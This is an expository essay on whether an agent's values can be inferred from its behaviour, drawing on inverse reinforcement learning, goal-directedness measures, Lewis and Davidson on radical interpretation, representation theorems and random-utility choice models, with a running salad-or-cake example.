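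A measure of total complexity ignores whether the planner serves the reward function. One commenter on Armstrong's post proposed fixing this by requiring a simple reward function and an effective planner. Several researchers have developed formal measures based on similar ideas.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask the prior question of whether a system has goals at all. They compare two descriptions of a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle reacts to its last move and to whatever is in front of it. As an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and takes a best step with probability 1 − ε, where ε is its error rate. They give each description a prior probability of one half and use Bayes' rule to update it on the triangle's moves. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description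 came out much more probable. When it reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, although 36 would have been enough, the agent description was still favoured by odds of about 100,000 to 1, because a simple reactive device would have been unlikely to get there at all.

At first sight this method needs no assumption of competence, since Orseau and colleagues treat every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Applying their formula to lunch shows what follows. (The calculation is not theirs.) If the woman buys salad at n of T lunches and cake at the rest, the probability of one such record, given that she wants salad, is

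∫₀¹ (1 − ε)ⁿ ε^(T−n) dε = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, n)],

where C(T, n) is the number of ways to choose n lunches out of T. If she wants cake, n and T − n change places, and the result is the same. Nine salads in ten lunches have a probability of 1/110 on either hypothesis, so the observer learns nothing about which she prefers. If he assumes instead that she errs less than half the time, the odds become about 170 to 1 in favour of salad. On the grid there are usually several wrong steps for each right one, so "always takes the best step" is a more exact prediction than "never takes it", and this lets the method tell goals apart. It also helps that the only candidate goals are the four balloons. "Wants to move exactly as it does" is not among them, and neither is an agent that reliably takes the worst step.

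*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores an agent by how much better one can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. For each utility function, the method uses the softmax policy that predicts best, whatever its level of skill. A mouse that goes towards the cheese four times in five scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and note that one could give a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance.

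That optional minus sign breaks the tie in Proposition 8 and amounts to assuming that people do better than chance by their own values. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) introduces a similar sign into a measure of intelligence that rates agents by the reward they collect across many environments. With a suitably symmetrical programming language, the scale is symmetric about zero, and an agent that ignores rewards scores zero. But the measure takes the rewards as given, so an observer using it to infer someone's values still has to assume that the person's score is positive.

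A sign does not remove the second degenerate pair, on which the agent always wants exactly what it does. By that standard everyone is perfectly competent. Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a research programme for a mathematical theory of agents, proposes a measure that does remove it. When the agent's beliefs are known, a utility function U scores

(complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the agent by U) − (complexity of U).

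The best candidates for the agent's values are those with the highest scores. With more invented numbers, the woman's case might look like this.

| Utility function | Simplest policy that does as well | Complexity of U | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants nothing | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wants exactly what she does | 1,000 | 1,005 | −5 |
| Wants the opposite of what she does | 5 | 1,005 | −1,000 |
| A sensible account | 400 | 100 | 300 |
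| The sensible account reversed | 5 | 105 | −100 |

A goal scores well if it is short to state and hard to achieve, and the agent still achieves it. A goal that only restates the agent's policy gains nothing, because it takes as many bits to state as the behaviour it explains. The reversed account scores badly because almost any simple policy would serve the reversed values better than the agent's does.

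The numbers are sensible only if complexity includes the amount of computation a program needs, as well as its length. A program that searches through every possible game of chess is short, and with unlimited time it would play perfectly, so if only length counted, playing chess well would not seem like an achievement. For this reason, Kosoy regards the length-only version as a toy model.

### What an assumption of competence adds

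Kosoy's measure handles the degenerate pairs better than any complexity penalty, but it does so by assuming that an agent's values are the ones it serves well. This assumption is related to what philosophers call charity, and no behaviour could establish it, because of the reversed pairs in Proposition 8.

Regular mistakes mislead an observer who makes this assumption, just as they mislead one who counts purchases. If the woman values salad but gives in to cake at nine lunches out of ten, "wants cake" and "wants salad" tie at 0.37 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. With the minus sign added, cake scores 0.37 and salad −0.37. Shah raised the same worry about the commenter's proposal on a larger scale. If human actions, through effects nobody yet understands, are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, a machine that assumes people are effective would infer that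 they want that future. The commenter had noticed that the rule also tends to pick out simple side effects of pursuing a goal instead of the goal itself. For example, everything people do increases entropy, so under this rule they could appear to want more entropy.

Competence is also relative to what the agent believes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states that identifying a goal from behavioural experiments would require full observability, an agent that maximises its utility perfectly in every new environment, and the freedom to design those environments. The paper describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for agents built from language models, and most of them are no more realistic for people. Orseau and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on the observer's background knowledge. *Goal-Directedness is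 in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Kosoy does not expect every system to have a definite utility function, and says that a rock has no canonical one. She hoped to show that the answer becomes stable for highly capable agents. She conjectured that if a perfect maximiser's policy fits two utility functions, then around any given course of events the two differ only by something like a change of scale. After a commenter questioned this, Kosoy agreed that it was false as stated. If one sets the right utility function to zero after some action that the agent never takes, the agent's policy is still optimal. She thinks a weaker version may hold.

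Even a weaker version would leave a problem for anyone who wants to use the inferred goals to help. Kosoy wants a machine that learns a person's goals and pursues them better than the person can. She expects the inference to become exact only as the person approaches perfect competence, when the machine would have nothing left to improve. For anyone less competent, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the gains from the machine's greater skill. She suggests giving the machine an advantage the person lacks, such as hardware that can run computations the person cannot.

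## Assuming that agents are mostly rational

Kosoy's measure assumes that an agent's values are the ones it serves well. Some philosophers think this assumption needs no behavioural evidence, because it follows from what desires are. On their view, a state that never moved someone towards salad could not be a desire for salad, so anyone who asks what a person wants has already assumed that she is roughly rational.

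### Lewis's Karl

The philosopher David Lewis set out the problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his history, and how all this would have gone in other circumstances. From these facts, the interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. Lewis used this imaginary interpreter to ask to what extent the physical facts settle the mental ones, not to propose a procedure that anyone could follow. The interpreter knows everything about Karl that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer would, and also knows the physical state of Karl's brain.

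Lewis answers that a common-sense theory of persons, made up of platitudes, defines "belief" and "desire". Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever more or less fits that theory. Lewis lists six principles, of which four concern Karl's language and two constrain what he believes and wants.

- *Rationalisation*: Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis spells this out as expected utility. If P(s) is the probability Karl gives to a state of the world s, and U(a, s) is the value to him of doing a in that state, then Karl's action must have the highest total Σₛ P(s) U(a, s) of any open to him.
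- *Charity*: Karl must believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire, in the interpreter's opinion.

Lewis preferred a version of charity that allows for differences between Karl's experiences and ours. A cruder version would simply give Karl our own beliefs and desires. On Lewis's version, the same way of learning from evidence must lead roughly to our beliefs given our evidence, and to Karl's given his. The same basic values must also lead roughly to our desires given our beliefs, and to Karl's given his. So if every salad Karl has eaten made him ill, we can interpret him as dreading salad. Lewis's version also allows for some differences in training, such as whether someone has learned to like raw eel.

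Lewis anticipated the complaint that what Karl "ought" to want is only our opinion, and replied by asking whether we should instead go by an opinion we don't hold. Charity is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and Lewis makes it openly.

### Why a thoroughly irrational agent would want nothing

Donald Davidson's interpreter faces a similar task but starts from speech. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), the interpreter's evidence cannot include detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs, so he has to work out meanings and beliefs together. As Lillehammer explains in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Davidson's principle of charity requires the interpreter to interpret the speaker as largely coherent and as responding to much the same features of the world as he does, with similar beliefs and desires.

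The argument for coherence is that an attitude gets its content partly from its connections with other attitudes. Someone who thinks that Harry is a bachelor must also think that he is a man and unmarried. If Sheila proposes to Harry, she must want to marry him or want something else that she thinks the proposal will bring about. The less coherent a person is, the less definite her beliefs and desires are, and if she were not coherent at all, she would have none.

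This rules out the account on which the woman loves cake, hates salad and always aims at what she likes least. If a state regularly leads her to choose salad, that is a reason to call it a desire for salad, and the reversed account gives no reason to call it anything else. Rationalisation does not rule out the other two degenerate pairs, because any behaviour is rational for someone who wants nothing or wants to do exactly what she does. Charity has to exclude both, because people do not normally have such desires.

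Lewis later weakened the claim about individuals. His *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. A certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in nearly every calculator of that model. A defective calculator in the same state still has that number in the register, even if the usual effects don't follow. An interpreter should therefore find the best account of Karl's kind and apply it to Karl, even if Karl is an odd case. Suppose a brain state makes almost everyone seek out salad but makes one unusual woman avoid it. On the amended view, she can want salad and defeat that desire every time, although most people could not. The interpreter could never learn this from her policy alone, and would have to look inside her head and compare it with other people's.

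### Which acts are the mistakes

The principles help much less with the woman who orders salad in advance and takes cake at the counter, who is not thoroughly irrational. She is mostly rational whether her mistake is the cake or the advance order, and she makes no mistakes at all if her tastes change with the hour. An interpreter who wanted to make her as rational as possible would have to conclude that her tastes change.

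Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis never told interpreters to do this. Lewis wrote that it is common sense to credit people with "a modicum of rationality", and he warned against reading more into them. On this reading, the right account of Karl is the one that best fits what people ordinarily expect of each other, including mistakes. The letters and later papers that Elliott quotes support him on what Lewis meant. But an observer needs to know whether this woman lapsed at this lunch, and common sense establishes only that people sometimes lapse.

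An observer might appeal to charity and point out that most people want to be healthy, but most people also like cake. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that three people with different desires and evidence who interpret someone charitably will arrive at three different interpretations. Davidson expected the basic values of well-informed people who understood one another to converge. Lillehammer replies that the argument supports this only for a limited range of fairly basic values, and Davidson himself placed questions of fairness and justice at some distance from that core. Harry can prefer ice cream and Andy pickled eels even though they understand each other perfectly well. Charity therefore helps an observer least where people's values differ, which is where the observer most needs to find out what someone values.

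### From preferences to probabilities and utilities

Rationalisation has two unknowns, the agent's beliefs and her desires. A woman who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or she may hate getting wet. In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to recover both her beliefs and her desires from her preferences between gambles. Here is a slightly simplified version of his method, with lunches as the prizes.

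1. Find an event that she treats as a fair coin. She prefers salad to cake, but she does not mind whether heads brings salad and tails cake or the other way round. Heads therefore has a probability of 1/2 for her.
2. Use the coin to measure values. Let salad be worth 10 and cake 0. If soup for certain is as good to her as a toss between salad and cake, soup is worth 5. If a sandwich is as good as a toss between salad and soup, it is worth 7.5.
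3. Use the values to measure other probabilities. Suppose that a sandwich is as good to her as a ticket that pays salad if it rains and cake if it does not. Then P(rain) × 10 = 7.5, so she gives rain a probability of 0.75.

A *representation theorem* states conditions under which such a method must succeed. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then exactly one set of probabilities and one set of utilities (apart from the choice of zero and unit) represents her as following a given decision rule. One common axiom, transitivity, rules out preferences that form a cycle.

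Elliott (2017) stresses in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* that the result is unique only relative to the decision rule. This matters for the sceptical problem because reversing both the rule and the utilities fits the same preferences equally well, just as it did with planners and reward functions. A representation theorem lets us measure someone's beliefs and desires if she pursues what she wants, but it cannot show that she pursues it.

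Zilhão (2003) points out in *From Radical Translation to Radical Interpretation and Back* that an experimenter also cannot check the rule by measuring her beliefs and desires first, because the measurement already assumes the rule. The experimenter can test the axioms, and people break them. Amos Tversky found that some people who compare options along two dimensions have preferences that run in a circle. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 U(1m) is greater than 0.10 U(5m) and the second implies the reverse, so no utilities fit both.

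Zilhão concludes that interpreters should give up the model of the rational gambler, at least for now, and return to something like empathy, imagining themselves in the other person's place. Empathy would lead an interpreter to expect the mistakes he would make himself, but it still would not show him which of the things he would do are mistakes.

### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing representation theorem can do what Lewis and Davidson seem to need. In their view, each theorem has at least one of three faults: it leaves conflicting interpretations open, it imposes conditions that no real person fully satisfies, or it requires information that the interpreter cannot get from the physical facts.

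**Underdetermination.** Lewis and Davidson both drew on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which concerns what a person would prefer to be true. Its assumptions are comparatively mild, but under them a person's preferences determine only the product of probability and utility. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the woman is thinking about tomorrow's lunch. A value of 0 means no better or worse than she expects things to be overall.

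| Tomorrow | First reading | Second reading | Product on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The café has a good salad | 0.5 × 10 | 0.25 × 20 | 5 |
| The café has a dull salad | 0.25 × 0 | 0.25 × 0 | 0 |
| The café is shut | 0.25 × (−20) | 0.5 × (−10) | −5 |

Both readings rank the three possibilities, and combinations of them, in the same order. "Good or dull", for example, is worth about 6.7 on the first reading and 10 on the second, and on both it comes between "good" and "dull". But the first reading makes her an optimist who dreads a closed café, and the second makes her a pessimist who loves a good salad. A friend who can either get the café to open or improve its salad needs to know which reading is correct. Turning a shut day into a dull one gains her 20 on the first reading and 10 on the second, while turning a dull day into a good one gains her 10 on the first and 20 on the second.

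The second reading comes from the first by multiplying each probability by 1 − 0.05u, where u is the utility beside it, and dividing that utility by the same factor. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson claim that conflicts of this kind arise for any two logically independent propositions whose products are not close to zero. That seems too strong, because if two propositions are equally desirable, the factor is the same for both and their order of probability cannot change. The problem remains when their desirability differs. It would disappear if her utilities had no upper or lower limit, since the factor would turn negative somewhere and give an impossible probability. But few people seem to have such preferences, and some decision theorists think it would be irrational to have them.

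For Davidson, the problem also affects language. His interpreter looks for meanings on which most of the sentences a speaker accepts are true. If a sentence has a probability of 0.6 on one reading and 0.4 on another, she may accept it on the first but not the second, and so her words may mean different things on the two readings.

We could try to separate the two readings by offering the woman a choice between a bottle of wine if the salad is good and the same bottle if the café is shut. Her choice shows which she thinks more likely only if the wine is worth the same to her in both cases. If it is worth twice as much with a good lunch, she may choose the first offer without thinking a good salad more likely than a shut café. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 relies on comparisons like this to derive unique probabilities, so it needs the same assumption.

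Savage deals with this by assuming that for every consequence there is an act that brings it about whatever happens, and that the agent has preferences about all such acts. Many of these acts are impossible. Later work by Gaifman and Liu needs only two such acts, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that even two is too many. Someone who believes that a meteorite may soon kill everyone would have to rank an act that has the same consequence whether or not everyone dies. If having desires required preferences like these, ordinary people would have no desires.

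**Inaccessibility.** James Joyce's theorem adds to Jeffrey's a second ordering, which ranks propositions by how confident the person is in them. Her preferences and this ordering together fix her probabilities. But the ordering is part of what the interpreter was trying to find out, and Joyce does not claim that one can derive it from preferences. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, a diner might prefer learning that if there is chicken there will be white wine to learning that if there is beef there will be beer. Such preferences would also fix her probabilities, but no choice reveals them. Offering her chicken with wine or beef with beer tests only her preference between the two meals.

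Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think the prospects for a suitable theorem are bleak, though they do not claim to have ruled out every future one. Their reason is that axioms weak enough to hold for everyone who has desires do not determine what those desires are, while stronger axioms exclude ordinary people or depend on facts about the mind.

### Doing without a theorem

Elliott's main reply is that Lewis did not need a representation theorem. A person can obey a decision theory without satisfying all the axioms used to prove a theorem about it. Jeffrey's theorem, for instance, requires preferences over uncountably many propositions, but his theory does not. Elliott also doubts that choices reveal preferences as directly as the argument assumes. What the woman would choose from a shorter menu depends on what she would believe if she saw it. She now prefers soup to salad, but if only those two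 were left at noon, she might take the salad because she would suspect that the soup was yesterday's.

More importantly, preferences were never meant to be the interpreter's only evidence. In Lewis's later work, probabilities P and utilities U fit a person's state only if they make sense of how she would act after any evidence she might receive. If she received evidence e, she would have to maximise expected utility according to U and P(· | e), her probabilities updated on e. For example, Karl may fear clowns even if no circus ever comes to town, because he would run if he saw a red nose.

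This extra evidence does not separate the two readings of the café, because they agree about what she prefers whatever she learns. (The calculation that follows is not Elliott's.) Suppose she learns that the salad will not be dull. On the first reading, the probabilities of "good" and "shut" become 2/3 and 1/3, so the expected value is 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0. On the second, they become 1/3 and 2/3, so the expected value is 1/3 × 20 − 2/3 × 10 = 0.

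Elliott accepts that principles of fit leave much open. Lewis added *principles of humanity*, which favour beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived the person's life. If the café has always been shut about one day in four, only the first reading gives her a sensible expectation, so the interpreter should choose it. This assumes that she learns sensibly from experience. A woman who once walked an hour in the rain to a locked door may really overestimate the risk, and the assumption would then mislead the interpreter.

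J. R. G. Williams raised a different difficulty, which Hattiangadi and Stefánsson call the problem of "bubble interpretations". On these interpretations, a person gives very little probability to events beyond her immediate surroundings and does not care about them. She might order tomorrow's lunch only because she likes pressing the button. Decision theory alone cannot exclude this reading. Williams therefore asks the interpreter to treat her as *substantively* rational, which means that she responds to the reasons she has and is not merely consistent. Someone who has lived through thousands of days has good reason to believe that tomorrow will come. Hattiangadi has argued that this still leaves beliefs and desires underdetermined.

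Williams also considered an "option-fatalist", who is always certain that she can do only what she actually does. Rationalisation can never count against this reading, because an action with no alternatives is automatically the best available. Elliott replies that nobody with a normal life and reasonable initial beliefs would become certain of this, so the interpreter can work out an agent's options and beliefs together. Both this answer and Williams's answer to the bubble problem depend on a view of what experience makes it reasonable to believe. Most people would share that view in these extreme cases, but it helps much less with the cake, where the woman has reasons on both sides.

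### Theorems for irrational agents

Another way to answer the trilemma is to prove a theorem that does apply to ordinary people. Elliott's theorem develops Ramsey's method and covers people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, who miss logical consequences of what they believe, and who maximise expected utility only for a limited class of gambles. Because the axioms concern only some of a person's preferences, the rest can be inconsistent to any degree, but the theorem also explains and predicts less of what she does. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) offers another theorem with weak assumptions, for measuring the subjective probabilities of partly irrational agents.

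Elliott's theorem weakens the assumption of rationality but does not remove it. If the woman properly evaluates coin tosses that decide whether she gets salad or cake for lunch, an interpreter can use her choices between tosses to measure how much she values each, and then ask whether what she does at the counter serves those values. But he has to know that these tosses are among the gambles she handles well. If the anxiety that may distort her advance orders also affects how she chooses between tosses, he will mistake its effects for her values. Elliott also does not think that preferences determine everything about a person's beliefs and utilities. Some facts, such as which propositions she has any opinion about, seem impossible to extract from preferences, which also leave out how her beliefs respond to what she perceives.

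### Known aims and hidden beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an observer with a much easier task. He sees how each possible action turns out and how much the agent values the result. The agent is an AI system that always does what it expects to be best, and it is right about the effects of its actions in the setting where he watches it. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent *grounded*. The observer does not know what the agent believes about the causes of those effects, and he wants to predict what it will do when something in its surroundings changes.

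In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the old data, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. All of these patients do well on B, and half do well on A. The system then moves to new patients, who all have good blood pressure because they take a second drug. The old data do not show how the other 60 per cent of patients would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were good. The system may therefore expect B to help anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of the new patients, and A anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. Two sets of beliefs can fit everything the observer has seen and still lead the system to choose different treatments.

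Their first theorem states exactly when he can rule an action out. In the simplest case, where a result is either good or bad, he can be sure that the agent will not choose action a if and only if, for some other action b,

P(good result and z, under b) > P(good result and z, under a) + 1 − P(z, under a),

where z is the condition that the change will impose on everyone. The left side is the least that b could achieve after the change, and the right side is the most that a could achieve. In the example, B's minimum of 0.4 is below A's maximum of 0.8, so he cannot exclude A. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of the original patients had good blood pressure, and that 85 per cent of all patients had it and did well on B, with 20 per cent for A. B's minimum of 0.85 would then exceed A's maximum of 0.3, and he could exclude A.

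Bellot and colleagues prove that even then, an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the agent regards its own decisions as fair or harmful. Someone watching the woman at lunch has less to go on than the observer in their proof, because he does not know her aims, and her beliefs may be wrong even on the days when he watches her.

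## Treating mistakes as random noise

An observer who cannot tell which of the woman's choices were mistakes may still assume that all her mistakes are random noise. Such mistakes should matter less as the observer sees more of her choices.

### Softmax choice

The usual way to make this precise is softmax choice. If option a is worth U(a) to the agent, she chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(U(a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(U(b)/σ),

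where the sum covers everything on the menu and σ, a positive number, is the amount of noise. Let salad be worth 2 to the woman and cake 1. With σ = 1 she buys salad with probability e² / (e² + e) = 0.73. Halving the noise raises this to 0.88 and doubling it lowers it to 0.62. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones: if cake were worth −3, she would buy it at fewer than one lunch in a hundred with σ = 1.

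To infer her values, an observer runs the formula backwards:

U(salad) − U(cake) = σ ln[P(salad) / P(cake)].

If she buys salad at nine lunches in ten, the gap is σ ln 9, or about 2.2σ. If she buys it at three lunches in four, the gap is about 1.1σ.

### Random utility models

The formula comes from *random utility models*, in which the value of each option has a fixed part and a random part that changes from one occasion to the next. The agent chooses the option with the highest total. Daniel McFadden used such a model in 1973 for single choices, and John Rust extended it in 1987 to choices with later consequences. They needed the random part because people in the same recorded situation do different things. A perfectly rational agent nearly always has one best action in each situation, so a model without noise would give such data a probability of zero.

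Softmax follows if the random parts are independent and have a particular bell-like, lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. Kang gives the proof. With σ = 1, the probability that the total for option a is at most x is exp(−e^(−(x − U(a)))). Write S for Σ_b exp(U(b)). Multiplying the density of a's total at x by the probability that every other total is lower gives

exp(U(a)) × e^(−x) × exp(−S e^(−x)),

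and integrating over all x leaves exp(U(a))/S, which is the softmax formula. Other distributions, including the normal, give no formula this simple. Rust and Pranjal Rawat concede in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the Gumbel assumption is restrictive, and they justify it by the computation it saves.

In Rust's model, the random part of the agent's choices is a private shock to her tastes, not a mistake, so she wanted cake on the days she bought it. Whether this is right affects what a friend should do if the options are to bring her salad every day or let her choose. In the example above, bringing salad is worth 2 per lunch. If her cake purchases are mistakes, letting her choose is worth 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.73, so the friend should bring salad. If they reflect passing tastes, letting her choose is worth ln(e² + e) = 2.31, because she gets whichever lunch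 she prefers that day, so the friend should let her choose.

Machine-learning researchers have read the randomness both as error and as passing tastes. *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, treats it as error and assumes that the agent plans as if she will make no errors later. She then values a menu of salad and cake at 2 in advance, the same as a menu of salad alone. An agent with passing tastes would walk further for the longer menu. But an observer who saw her do so could also conclude that she likes the café itself, so he can use her walk to tell the two readings apart only if he already knows that she does not care which café she eats in.

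### What an error rate adds

The two-situation example shows how much an assumption about noise contributes to the inference. The woman orders salad in advance and takes cake at the counter. Suppose that in each situation she independently picks the worse lunch with probability e, and that the observer initially considers the four value orderings equally likely. Under the ordering that matches both choices, she made no errors, and her behaviour has probability (1 − e)². Under each of the two orderings that differ in one situation, she made one error, and the probability is e(1 − e). Under the opposite ordering, she made two errors, and the probability is e². These four probabilities add up to 1, so if e is known, they are also the probabilities the observer assigns to the orderings after seeing her choices.

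| Better in advance, better at the counter | e = 0.1 | e anywhere from 0 to 1 | e anywhere from 0 to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad, cake (matches her behaviour) | 0.81 | 1/3 | 7/12 |
| Salad, salad | 0.09 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Cake, cake | 0.09 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Cake, salad (the opposite) | 0.01 | 1/3 | 1/12 |

In the third column, the observer treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and her apparent values tie with their opposites, as they did under Orseau and colleagues' formula. He can break the tie by assuming that she is right more often than wrong, without knowing her exact error rate. Softmax already includes this assumption, because σ is positive and so the better option is always more probable.

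Even if the observer also assumes that the same lunch is better for her in both situations, he still cannot tell whether the cake was a lapse. Whether the better lunch is salad or cake, she made exactly one error, so the two possibilities are equally probable at every error rate.

### Choices that lead to other choices

Many choices matter mainly for what they lead to. Let Q(s,a) be the total value that an agent expects if she does a in situation s and carries on from there. A softmax agent in Rust's model chooses according to Q. Her behaviour fixes the gaps

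Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = σ ln[π(a|s) / π(a′|s)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that she does a in s, and it fixes nothing else. With S situations and A actions in each, the gaps supply S(A − 1) independent numbers. The rewards alone are S × A numbers.

One reward function fits any softmax agent. With σ = 1 it is

r(s,a) = ln π(a|s),

so that each action is worth the logarithm of how often she takes it. The exponentials of these rewards add up to 1 in every situation, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so every future is worth 0 and she has no reason to look ahead. Rawat and Rust call this solution trivial. It is the softmax counterpart of the degenerate pair on which she always wants exactly what she does, and it survives even though the observer now knows her planner. All the other solutions differ from it by reward shaping.

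Economists get a single answer by adding assumptions. They usually assume that they know the agent's discount factor and that her beliefs match the true probabilities (rational expectations). They then need either a formula for the rewards with few unknowns or an *anchor*, a known reward for one action in each situation, as in the study of bus engines. An anchor reduces the number of unknown rewards to S(A − 1), and the observer can then solve for all of them.

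Rawat and Rust warn that if the anchor is wrong, the model's predictions about changed circumstances may fail, even though it still fits the observed behaviour perfectly. They describe a recent study of people who read serial fiction in paid instalments, which used quitting as the anchor and set its value at zero. This separates readers' enjoyment of the current chapter from their hope that later ones will be better. Zero is a reasonable value for a reader who merely loses interest, but for one who quits late at night, quitting also has the value of extra sleep.

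*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that anchoring on an average reward in each situation, instead of on one action, also gives a unique answer. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply that average. The paper also proves that an observer can compare two policies without any anchor, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same, because the difference in value between the policies is the same under every reward function that fits, including the trivial one. A friend who believes the softmax model and only wants to choose between two lunch plans at the usual café therefore doesn't need an anchor.

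Machine-learning researchers more often restrict the form of the reward function. A common restriction is to make it a weighted sum of a few features, such as the length and safety of a route. Brian Ziebart and colleagues did this for taxi drivers in Pittsburgh in 2008 and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes they had held back for testing. Google Maps has since applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips, reportedly improving route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Another restriction is to make the reward depend only on the situation, not on the action. Justin Fu and colleagues proved in 2018 that the reward can then be recovered, up to a constant, if the outcome of every action is also certain. They tested their method on simulated four-legged ants. After they disabled two legs, an ant trained on the recovered reward learned to crawl, while one trained only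 to imitate failed completely.

These results are useful for predicting drivers' behaviour or controlling robots, but they are weaker evidence that the recovered rewards are what people value. If most drivers overestimate how fast the motorway is, a model can predict their routes well by giving motorways a higher reward.

### Noise of any shape

The discussion so far has assumed a particular distribution for the noise. In *quantal response equilibrium*, a model economists use to study games, each player's payoffs carry random errors, and each player correctly anticipates how often the others will choose each action. The model fitted laboratory data so well that Colin Camerer and colleagues suggested in 2004 that it should replace the standard error-free equilibrium as the benchmark. But Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*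 that, if the error distribution is not specified in advance, the model can fit any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game. This is true even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions.

The proof also covers a single person choosing alone, and its construction applies to the lunch example. Suppose salad is worth 1 more than cake to the woman, but she buys cake nine times in ten. Suppose she judges salad exactly, but overrates cake by 1.5 with probability 0.9 and underrates it by 13.5 with probability 0.1. Her average error is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 13.5 = 0, so she has no overall tendency to overrate cake. Yet cake looks better to her than salad at nine lunches in ten, and she buys it.

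Haile and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the errors on both lunches have the same distribution, as long as the errors can depend on each other. Suppose the error on salad is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5.5 and 5.5. The error on cake is 1.1 higher, unless that would put it above 5.5, in which case we subtract 11 from the result. Both errors then have the same distribution, with an average of zero. Cake still wins nine times in ten, because 1.1 is more than the true gap between the lunches and we subtract 11 only one time in ten.

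If the errors are both independent and identically distributed, the better option is again the more probable one. The softmax version restricts behaviour further. It can exclude most patterns of play when there are three or more actions, but it may exclude very little in a symmetric game with two actions per player. Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit is little evidence for the equilibrium model unless the assumptions about noise made a bad fit possible, though they do not conclude that the model is wrong. They recommend holding the noise fixed across related games and testing whether behaviour changes as predicted.

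Their experimenters set the payoffs themselves, but the woman's observer has to find both the values and the noise. Steven Berry showed in 1994 that, for any given distribution of noise, each set of choice probabilities fits exactly one set of average utilities. Haile and colleagues show that, for any given utilities, some distribution of noise fits the choice probabilities. The observer can therefore choose either the values or the noise freely and adjust the other to match, just as with planners and reward functions.

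### Response times

How long someone takes to choose may provide the missing information about the noise. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer 2021) starts from the same difficulty. If preferring x to y means that x has the higher utility on average over all occasions, and the noise can have any shape, then no choice frequencies, however lopsided, reveal which option an agent prefers.

Requiring the noise to be symmetric around its average would solve this, but symmetry can fail in ordinary cases. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20 units. A sum m has utility m^α for her, and α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 with her mood. She takes the gamble only when α is above 1, which is 40 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes symmetry therefore concludes that she prefers the sure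 thing. But the gamble's expected utility minus the utility of the sure thing ranges from −0.83 to 2.31 and averages 0.05, so the gamble is slightly better for her on average.

That average depends on how utilities in one mood compare with utilities in another. The example fixes the utility of 1 unit at 1 in every mood. If we instead fix the utility of 20 units at 1 in every mood, the average favours the sure thing, also by about 0.05 (this second calculation is not in the paper). She makes the same choice in each mood under both scales, so we cannot tell from her choices alone which scale is right.

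Response times help because people decide faster when the options are further apart. Psychologists have found this when people pick the larger of two numbers or a favourite colour, and economists have found it in choices about risk and delay. A conference abstract published by the American Economic Association reports a similar pattern in millions of bargaining exchanges on eBay. Sellers accept good offers and reject bad ones quickly, but take hours longer to accept bad offers or reject good ones.

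Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that response time falls as the momentary gap in utility widens, without assuming how steeply. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses x, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of x-choices and y-choices that she makes within time t. Their first theorem is that she prefers x to y, or is indifferent, if

p F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p) F_y(t) for every t.

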